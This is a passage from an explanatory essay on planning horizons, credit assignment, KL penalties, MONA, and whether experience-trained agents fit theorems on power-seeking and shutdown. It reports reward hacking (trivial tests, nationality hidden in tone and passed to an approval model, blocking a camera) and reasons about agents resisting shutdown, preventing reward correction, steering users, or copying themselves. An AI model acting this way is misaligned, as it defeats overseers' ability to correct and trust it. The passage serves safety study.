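A model's activity may also predict a later word without influencing it, in which case it isn't a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the larger models of three families. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes often, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, relied on the rhyme word in the first line throughout. This doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, who could intervene at that word as well as at the line break.

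How far ahead a model plans depends on its training task as well as its size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded information about the next few tokens, while models trained on a path-finding task encoded much more about distant ones, even though they were trained only to predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that long-range planning is rare in ordinary text partly because training supplies the correct next token even when the model has failed to prepare for it. They expect more pressure to plan when models learn by reinforcement from their own outputs, because the rest of an output then has to follow from any earlier mistakes.

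This planning doesn't make the theorems apply to a predictor, because the theorems are about goals over outcomes, not how far ahead a computation looks. But it does show that a model with a short-sighted objective can plan.

### Characters with long horizons

A poet who wants a rhyme chooses the earlier words to suit it, and a model that predicts poets well has to do the same. The same applies to predicting people with more ambitious aims. Janus's *Simulators* argues that GPT models do not seem to be agents overall, but that the right text can make them behave in goal-directed ways. On this view, the model is a simulator, and the characters it produces are *simulacra*, some of which are agents. Similarly, the laws of physics have no goals, though they govern both a general planning a campaign and a rock rolling down a hill.

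A predictor can write a weather report, which has no goals, and then the diary of a politician who has been planning for decades, so it has no single planning horizon that the discount factor γ in a theorem could represent. It can still reproduce instrumentally convergent goals from its training data, because most of the people who wrote that data wanted to stay alive, earn money and have influence, and they gave similar wishes to the machines in their fiction.

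How often this happens depends on the text, not on how many reward functions favour it. Suppose a computer resists being switched off in a tenth of the stories that open a certain way. A good predictor that samples from its own probabilities will write resistance into about a tenth of its continuations, whereas a return maximizer would resist either every time or never, depending on whether resistance gave the higher return. A different opening can raise the predictor's proportion, and after three chapters of a thriller about a rogue machine it could be close to one. If developers have connected the model to tools, the character's orders for more servers are real orders, even though nothing in the training objective favoured having more servers.

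Imitating people does not limit a predictor to human abilities either. Someone who publishes a list of scrambled passwords, each followed by the original, started with the originals. A model reading from left to right sees each scrambled version first and would have to crack it to predict the original. Predicting a text can thus be much harder than writing it, and a network that became very good at prediction might work very differently from the people it imitates. Janus's description also applies only insofar as the model is "inner-aligned", meaning roughly that training has produced something that only predicts. Such a model should have a low loss on the training text, but a low loss does not show that a model is inner-aligned, because it measures only the model's outputs and not the process that produced them.

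## How does training on long-run reward remove myopia?

Prediction training does not adjust a model based on the effects of its words. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text or actions it produces itself, and the size of each adjustment depends on the reward that follows. An early action can therefore become more likely because of what it makes possible later. Working out which earlier actions deserve a reward is called *credit assignment*.

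### The two updates side by side

Both kinds of training repeatedly adjust the model's parameters θ in a direction that makes certain outputs more likely:

Next-token prediction: Δθ ∝ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Policy gradient: Δθ ∝ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In the first line, xₜ is a token from the data, and every token has the same weight. In the second, aₜ is an action the model chose in state sₜ, π is the probability its policy gave that action, and Gₜ is the return from step t onward. Gₜ weights the update for each action, so training more strongly reinforces actions that are followed by more reward.

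Suppose a coding agent works in two steps. First it either reads the project's documentation or skips it, and earns nothing either way. Then it attempts a repair, which earns 1 if it works. The repair works 80% of the time after reading and 20% of the time after skipping. In the human work logs that the model was pretrained on, people read the documentation 30% of the time. If p is the model's current probability of reading, the average push on the log-odds of reading is:

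| | Next-token update | Policy-gradient update |
|---|---|---|
| Average push | 0.3 − p | 0.6γ · p(1 − p) |
| Value of p where it settles | 0.3 | 1, if γ is above 0 |
| Effect of a 99% success rate after reading | None | A stronger push |

The 0.6 is the difference between the two success rates. The predictor ends up reading as often as people did, whether or not reading helped them, while the return maximizer learns to always read, even though reading itself never earned any reward. The push disappears at γ = 0. If reading also carried a time penalty of 0.1, the push would be (0.6γ − 0.1) · p(1 − p), and an agent with γ below one sixth would learn to stop reading.

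The same credit can enter through prediction training if developers select the data by outcome. Suppose they keep only the logs in which the repair worked and train the model to predict them. Reading appears in 63% of these logs, so the model learns to read 63% of the time. If the model then generates new logs and the developers retrain it on the successful ones, the figure rises to 87%, and after a third round to 96%. This is effectively a policy-gradient method, since it gives successful runs a weight of 1 and failed runs a weight of 0. Whether the model is myopic therefore depends on how developers chose the data as well as on the loss function.

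### How far credit reaches at each stage

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and a single reward tends to cover more of the model's behaviour in later stages. The lengths below, except in the last row, follow *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models.

| Stage | What one reward covers | Typical length | What an early action can set up |
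|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from fixed text | One token | 1 token | Nothing |
| Preference training on single replies | One reply | About 500 tokens | The rest of the reply |
| RLVR on one problem | One solution, with its reasoning | 500 to over 30,000 tokens | Later reasoning |
| Many-step tool use | One task | 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 tokens or more | Files, information and access |
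| Learning across a deployment | Many tasks | No fixed end | Later tasks, users and the agent's own position |

In preference training, people compare replies, and a second model learns to predict their judgments and supplies the reward. If the reward covers only one reply, training can favour flattering the user in that reply, but it doesn't reward making the user easier to please later.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides whether the final answer is right. The horizon can be long in tokens. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition. But the model's early reasoning can influence only its later reasoning, so the useful strategies are things like checking a result or keeping good notes, and there is little for the model to gain power over.

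Tools let an agent change its environment. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes a typical setup. The agent takes a series of actions, sees a response to each one, and finally submits an answer. It gets a reward of 1 or 0, which depends only on the question and that answer. Every action along the way gets its credit from this final reward, so unless the developers add a penalty, training reinforces a request for wider permissions in the same way as a web search or reading documentation.

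GRPO, a common training method, samples several attempts at the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. According to Zhang, it gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This is crude, but over many attempts, actions that help still get more credit on average than those that don't.

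Equal credit also means that it doesn't matter how long before the reward an action occurs. In the theorems' terms, γ is 1 until the episode ends, and reward after that doesn't count. An agent trained this way gains from running until it submits its answer, and from any resources that help it do so, but gains nothing from running afterward.

In practice, though, credit does not reach back across the whole episode, because chance obscures small effects. If an early action raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, about four attempts with the action and four without it are enough to make the difference twice its standard error. If it raises the rate only from 50% to 51%, this takes about 20,000 attempts of each kind. Training can therefore easily miss a weak advantage from acquiring some resource early in a long task, even if the optimal policy would exploit it.

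Researchers are working to remove this limitation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found a common pattern in which a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so developers create feedback for individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, mixes credit for the whole episode with comparisons of single steps, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two simulated task suites, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Step-level credit makes long-run optimization more accurate, rather than bringing back myopia, if it estimates how much a step contributed to the final outcome.

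The last row of the table is easy to confuse with long-term memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode from a session, which is one continuous period of interaction and may contain many episodes. A customer-service agent might keep notes on its customers for years. But if its developers train it on each complaint separately, it gets no credit for making next month's complaints easier to settle. It would get that credit only if the return covered both months, as in the continuing stream of experience that Silver and Sutton propose.

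### Selection by an outer loop

Training can also credit an agent for effects beyond its official horizon when a process outside the agent selects for results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with learners meant to be short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For instance, a news recommender meant to predict clicks can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

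In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point at the next step, so it increases the agent's discounted return only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. With γ set to 0, the agent should defect, and when trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method, it almost always did.

They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, but those that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores when the learners were compared, so they were copied. In a similar test with a prediction task, learners gave worse predictions that made later targets easier to predict.

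A discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs at γ = 0, Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperation coincides with high rewards and can look better than it is.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix the problem by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This worked well in the simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The researchers built the simulation on the assumption that recommendations change readers,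 so the results don't show how strongly real recommendations do.

A company could unintentionally create a similar loop if it trained a chatbot one reply at a time but kept whichever version retained the most subscribers. It would then be selecting for effects over months. This selection would be weak because a company compares few versions, whereas gradient descent makes many thousands of updates.

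### What a drift penalty preserves

When developers train a pretrained model on rewards, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original:

J = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and r(x) is the reward for an output x. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new model's outputs, measured in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the best policy under this objective:

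π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, which helps explain why the model stays fluent and varied. An output the original model would never produce remains impossible.

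For the coding agent, the odds of reading the documentation become (0.3/0.7) · exp(0.6/β). The probability of reading is 0.31 at β = 10, 0.44 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. A strong penalty (high β) weakens the optimization and keeps the agent close to human habits, but it doesn't shorten the horizon, because reading still gets credit for the later repair.

A longer horizon can even make the penalty less effective. Suppose that switching to an unusual strategy adds 10 nats of KL divergence once, after which the strategy earns an extra 0.1 reward per step. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1 unit of reward, so the switch yields a net gain in any episode with more than ten steps left. The penalty stays low after the switch because a good predictor continues the patterns in its context, so strange behaviour is no longer improbable once the transcript contains it.

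Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this weakness in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They consider an ideal Bayesian predictor that has learned to imitate trusted people, and an agent that is penalized for departing from the predictor's behavior. When something unprecedented happens, the agent can achieve nearly the highest possible reward with a small total penalty. The bound on that penalty depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the goal and the new event. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved, and it does not depend directly on how much data the predictor learned from.

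A predictor can compare the hypothesis that people always behave normally with the hypothesis that they behave normally until the first power cut of a new kind and maximize reward from then on. The two fit the data equally well until such a power cut occurs. The second takes only slightly longer to state, so a careful predictor can't give it a negligible probability. The agent waits for the power cut and then maximizes reward, although no person would. More data rules out some of these events as triggers, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events run out extremely slowly.

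They also tested part of the argument on a real model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was an automatic classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the original model for the penalty. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with no discounting. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode instead of a fixed β. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always take a course that the original model would take once in 22,000 times.

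With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used much of its budget early on to establish mutual silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teacher to this one in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%. Longer conversations with the same total budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make the silences rarer, and with 20 nats they made them more frequent.

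The experiment covers only one reward and a handful of training runs, and the teacher's silence is far from power-seeking. The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no one can build. Still, the experiment shows that a budget that looks tight per token can allow a complete change of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues propose penalizing drift from a more cautious imitator instead, which asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, but nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently.

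### Restoring myopia with MONA

A more direct remedy is to stop rewards from reaching earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined this with a way to keep the agent useful. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximizes only

r_now + r_approval

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The estimate must not depend on what happens afterwards. A robot vacuum trained with γ = 0 on immediate reward alone would run its battery flat, but it would learn to dock if the overseer's approval of docking were added. It would not learn a way to get more reward if the overseer didn't see the point of it.

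MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. A MONA agent only has an incentive to control the immediate result and the overseer's approval. It might still try to impress the overseer, but it has no reason to prepare a trick for a later step.

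The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Weak tests made the later reward easier to get, so training reinforced them by the same mechanism that reinforces reading documentation. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

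The first environment is partly artificial because the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer. Without that instruction, the model was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor almost never found nationality in its summaries, because it had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. Switching the nationality on otherwise identical applications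 sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's.

The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, rather than learning from the monitor to hide it. In one run they accidentally reversed the sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the result was much the same.

The third environment is a small grid in which the agent pushes boxes into a hole for one point each. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is one box. An agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. As the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon, agents became more likely to block it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports rates from the original team's released data for agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method:

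| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed the trick from an agent that began training with it, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

The choice of approval affects whether the agent learns to hack its reward. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries. This approval had brought outcomes back into the objective, much as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did, and the hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues also cite later research on recommenders that tamper with their users' preferences, and report that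 others have since demonstrated related behaviour in language models.

If a perfect forecaster sets approval equal to the true value of the best possible future, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task. In an environment where that policy avoids shutdown, the MONA agent would too. MONA therefore restrains power-seeking only to the extent that overseers don't see the benefits of seizing power, or refuse to approve it despite them. Refusal is more reassuring, and it requires an overseer who judges whether a plan is acceptable as well as whether it will work.

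MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and which an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned. The method also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. But the agent can do more than imitate. In theory, if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

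Heath replaced the ideal approval in the grid with approval learned from examples. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. The agent could barely push a box, so it had little opportunity to cheat, and the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

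Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a review of their team's research at Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar still describe MONA as an alternative to giving overseers more help, for cases where overseers would not detect a hack.

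## Would agents that learn from open-ended experience fit the theorems?

In MONA, an overseer judges each action without waiting for its results. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want agents to learn from those results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they call judgments like the overseer's "human prejudgement" and argue that they limit what an agent can achieve, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its human rater undervalues. Farquhar and colleagues illustrated the same drawback with move 37, but Silver and Sutton treat it as a reason to drop the method.

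### Streams and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton argue that text written by people is running out as a source of progress and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They want agents to produce most of their own training data by acting. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

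The agents they describe would learn from a continuous stream of experience and retain that learning from month to month. A health agent might follow a user's sleep, activity and diet for many months, and a science agent might spend years looking for a new material. Each would act "to maximise long-term success" at its goal, even when a single step brings no benefit or does harm in the short run.

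Agents that learn from open-ended experience would have *grounded* rewards, meaning rewards that measure what an action did to the world. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it is prejudging. People can therefore still supply rewards, but only as part of the environment. Silver and Sutton list many other possible signals, including exam results, carbon dioxide levels, likes, profit and income. An agent rewarded for income would need no instrumental reason to gather money, because money would already be its objective.

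An agent that maximized a single signal would make a poor general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one number. The mixture would then change over time in response to the user's satisfaction. They describe this as optimization on two levels, with user feedback at the top and the measured signals below.

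They contrast all this with systems that answer at once and can't optimize the later effects of their actions. That description was only partly true in April 2025, and it poorly fits models that now train on tool use lasting a hundred turns. The remaining difference is that these models train on long tasks that end, while the proposed agents would keep acting and learning indefinitely.

### Two attempts to build one

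Both men have since left their employers to work on the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. It has a computing deal with Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*) and money from Sovereign AI, a British government fund.

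Sequoia Capital, an investor in Ineffable Intelligence, describes the company's plan in more radical terms than the 2025 paper did. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia promises an agent that learns endlessly from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". This agent would use no pretraining and no imitation, whereas AlphaProof began with human proofs.

Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, which aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed seem to disagree with Ineffable about simulated worlds. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the real world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must always keep updating its approximations. They also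 call synthetic data a big mistake.

The main technical obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton told the podcast that it is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units of the network. That is a forecast, and Sutton may be biased because he has a company to build. Leading models still do most of their learning before release.

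The difference between the two companies matters for instrumental convergence. An agent in a simulated world can learn that resources and survival are useful there without being able to take anything from anyone outside it, whereas an agent that learns in the real world practises on real resources from the start.

### The stream against the theorems' conditions

No theorem requires an agent to have a particular history. Turner and colleagues' results describe optimal policies, however the agent came by them, so the comparison depends on the agent's objective and environment:

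| In the shutdown theorem | An agent in a stream | A leading language model in 2026 training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward counts forever | For months or years, if its designers choose so | Until the task ends |
| Reward depends on the state of the world | Yes, through measurements | Partly, often only through a check of the final answer |
| The reward function never changes | No, users keep adjusting it | It differs between tasks |
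| The agent can't return from shutdown | Possibly | It can, because another episode follows |
| The agent sees the whole state | No | No |
| The policy is optimal | No, it is still learning | No |

On the second row, an agent that learns from experience fits the theorems better than a predictor does, because goals about texts produced no convergence. A heart rate or a bank balance is a fact about the world outside the agent's output, and some actions leave the agent better able to affect it than others do.

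The first row needs more care because an agent can learn from a long stream of experience without having a long horizon. If an agent decides once a minute, an effective horizon of a year requires a discount factor γ of about 0.999998. With γ at 0.99, the same agent would look only about 100 minutes ahead, even if it went on learning for decades. Silver and Sutton don't name a discount factor, but their examples need either one very close to 1 or an average-reward objective.

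An agent in a stream also can't wait for the final return before it learns, since there isn't one. It has to keep an estimate V of the return from each state and correct each estimate with the next one, a method called *temporal difference learning*:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward on the way there, and α sets the size of the correction. If the vacuum cleaner has learned that a full battery is valuable, arriving at the dock raises its estimate of the value of the state before, and later updates do the same for earlier states along the route. Credit can in principle travel back any distance this way, but in practice errors travel back too, so a stated horizon of a year doesn't guarantee that the agent can plan for a year.

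The changing reward function departs less from the theorems than it seems to. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that one can also view human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the mixture of signals as a means of earning it. On this reading the reward function is fixed, but the user's feedback is part of the state that the agent's actions can change.

Leading language models fit the theorems less well on horizon and resets, and they start from human habits, good and bad, which the theorems leave out. An agent with no pretraining would have no human habits to imitate, so any tendency to gain power would have to come from its rewards and environment, which is much closer to what the theorems describe.

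### When the return stops

The theorems and ordinary training practice differ most in how they treat shutdown. In the theorems, an agent that has been shut down keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. Most training code instead gives everything after the end of an episode a value of 0 by leaving γV(s′) out of the update.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that these two pictures agree in one case. They defined an agent's death as the point after which the environment sends it no further observation or reward. If the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to 0.98, the missing 0.02 is the chance of dying at that step. They showed that, for an agent that maximizes return, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of exactly 0.

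Fixing that number has large consequences. In the theorems' model, subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, because shutdown's reward falls along with the rest. If shutdown always counts as 0, the same subtraction can turn the worst outcome into the best. Suppose an agent can choose at once between shutdown and nine other permanent states, and each of the nine has an independent, uniformly random reward:

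| Range of rewards | Chance that avoiding shutdown is best if shutdown has a random reward too | The same chance if shutdown ends the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| −0.9 to 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The middle column shows the earlier result. In the last column, the agent avoids shutdown if at least one of the nine rewards is above 0. The swapping argument no longer works, because it applies only when shutdown can take any other state's reward. More options still make the agent more likely to avoid shutdown, but only if some of them have rewards above 0.

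Martin and colleagues proved how an ideal agent that knows its environment exactly behaves in the two extreme cases. If rewards can't be negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

The same effect appears in everyday reward design. Take a task that needs 20 steps and pays 10 on completion, in an episode that can last up to 1,000 steps. The agent may also stop at any time without finishing. With no discounting, the returns are:

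| Reward per step | Stop at once | Finish at step 20 | Finish at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0 | 12 | 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 8 | −90 |
| −0.6 | 0 | −2 | −590 |

A small bonus per step makes it best to delay finishing until the last moment. A small penalty makes it best to work quickly, and a large one makes it best to give up immediately.

Language models trained on one reward at the end of a task are in the second row, where lasting longer than the task requires brings no extra reward. Adding 1 to the score of every attempt doesn't affect their training under GRPO either, because GRPO compares each score with the group average, so the addition cancels out. A bonus or penalty for each step would not cancel out, because attempts differ in length.

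Agents in a stream would be more exposed to this, because they collect reward all the time and its sign may depend on an arbitrary choice about how to measure it. Suppose a science agent's reward is the negative of the carbon dioxide level. The reward is then always negative, so if the return stops accumulating at shutdown, the agent does best by shutting down immediately. If the reward is instead how far the level is below some high baseline, it may be positive at every step, and the agent then gains from running as long as possible. An engineer could easily pick either version without thinking about shutdown.

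This reasoning applies to an agent that values the rewards it will receive. If the agent's goal is instead about the atmosphere, the carbon dioxide level still matters after shutdown, so the agent should compare the air with and without its continued work. The sign of the rewards is then irrelevant, and the theorems' version of shutdown, which has its own lasting reward, is the better model.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent built to prefer death would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it could improve itself much further. They also warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. It could have reason to do something terrible if that were the surest way to get people to switch it off or to stop them from restarting it.

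Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI, an ideal learner that considers every computable environment, becomes certain in the long run that its actual course of action won't kill it, even when each step carries a risk. An agent never observes its own death, so all its observations are consistent with being safe. If an agent starts with even odds between a world with a 1% chance of death at each step and a world with none, then after surviving 100 steps it gives the dangerous world a probability of 27%, and after 500 steps less than 1%. AIXI can still believe that other actions would be fatal, such as jumping off a cliff it has always avoided.

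In one respect, a single stream of experience fits the argument for self-preservation worse than episodes do. An agent trained on a million episodes has lost reward to early endings many times, and training has adjusted it each time, but an agent with one life can't learn by trial and error to avoid a permanent shutdown. It would have to work out the danger from a model of the world or from what happened to other agents. Silver and Sutton want their agents to have such a model.

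### Three safety claims and the case against them

Silver and Sutton say that their approach increases some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that reason very differently from humans may be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton also describe three possible safety benefits.

Silver and Sutton suggest three ways that learning from experience could make agents safer. First, unlike a fixed system, an agent that keeps learning can notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress, and change it. Second, people can correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If an agent makes too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect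 alignment. Third, experience in the physical world takes time. Trials of a new drug, for example, can't be finished overnight, and such delays might slow an AI system's self-improvement.

The claim that physical trials slow an agent down is the easiest to assess, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goal. It is right about drugs but doesn't cover mathematics, software or persuasion. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's best example, generated a hundred million proofs without physical trials, and an agent that learns in a simulated world also avoids the delay. When feedback is slow, the people who are supposed to correct the reward may have to wait just as long as the agent to see what went wrong.

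The other two claims assume that the agent will let people's reactions change its behavior. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes this. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of AI. But Byrnes argues that an agent that can recognize distress has only learned a fact about people. It still needs a motive to care about that fact, and if its reward falls when people show signs of distress, it can also raise the reward by suppressing the signs.

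In Byrnes's examples, if the fitness assistant is rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on heart rate and sleep, it could force the user to exercise and then drug them. An agent asked to help someone learn Spanish over five years could do better with more money, more copies of itself and some influence over the examiner. These examples are deliberately extreme, and most would require an agent with great power. The Spanish example is the closest to Bostrom's thesis because the goal is harmless, the horizon is long and more resources would help.

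Engineers already handle milder versions of this problem with what Byrnes calls the usual debugging loop. They train the agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive and profitable systems. It fails once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the engineers' intervention and work around it, as a person might pack a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed.

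An agent's horizon affects whether it gains by preventing changes to its reward. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ earns 1 per step from an activity that its users will notice after ten steps, when they will change the reward and the activity will stop. If the agent judges plans by its present reward, letting this happen is worth (1−γ¹⁰)/(1−γ). Spending the first five steps, without reward, making sure that the users never notice is worth γ⁵/(1−γ).

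| γ | Accept the correction | Prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 95.1 |

The switch happens at a γ of about 0.91, which gives an effective horizon of eleven steps, close to the time until the correction. An agent whose episode ended before the users reacted would have no reason to interfere. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's proposal because they want people to correct the reward over months, in agents that also plan over months.

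The agent might instead count whatever it will earn under the new reward. It would then accept the correction if the new reward were almost as easy to earn as the old one (at least 95% as easy at γ = 0.99). This agent would no longer defend its present goal, but it would prefer easy goals to hard ones.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formally studies agents that learn their reward function while acting. Suppose a user can't decide between training for a marathon and going for daily walks, and the agent could get a reward of 0.3 per step with the first goal and 0.9 with the second. If both choices are equally likely, the agent expects 0.6 per step by leaving the decision to the user, but it can get 0.9 by talking the user into walking. The paper shows that such agents may steer the learning process, refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse under every reward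 function they are considering.

The paper calls a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. It calls the process *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its reward only by learning facts about the environment, such as what the user already wanted before meeting the agent. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Silver and Sutton's proposal has neither property as it stands, because the agent's behaviour affects the user's satisfaction, which in turn adjusts the reward. Their health assistant's world model would even predict what the user will say.

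Byrnes replies that the two-level design only chooses among reward functions. If a hundred adjustable weights define the possible rewards, and every setting would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, then a clever way of choosing the setting doesn't help. The weak point of this reply is the claim that every setting would fail. Byrnes supports it by offering to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, and by pointing out that nobody has produced a convincing one. That is a good reason for doubt but not a proof, and Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists.

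Byrnes mentions another limit of learning by trial and error. An agent that chooses plans using a learned value estimate V finds out the real reward only afterwards. If it keeps learning from a stream of experience, it can correct most of its mistakes. But if it has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

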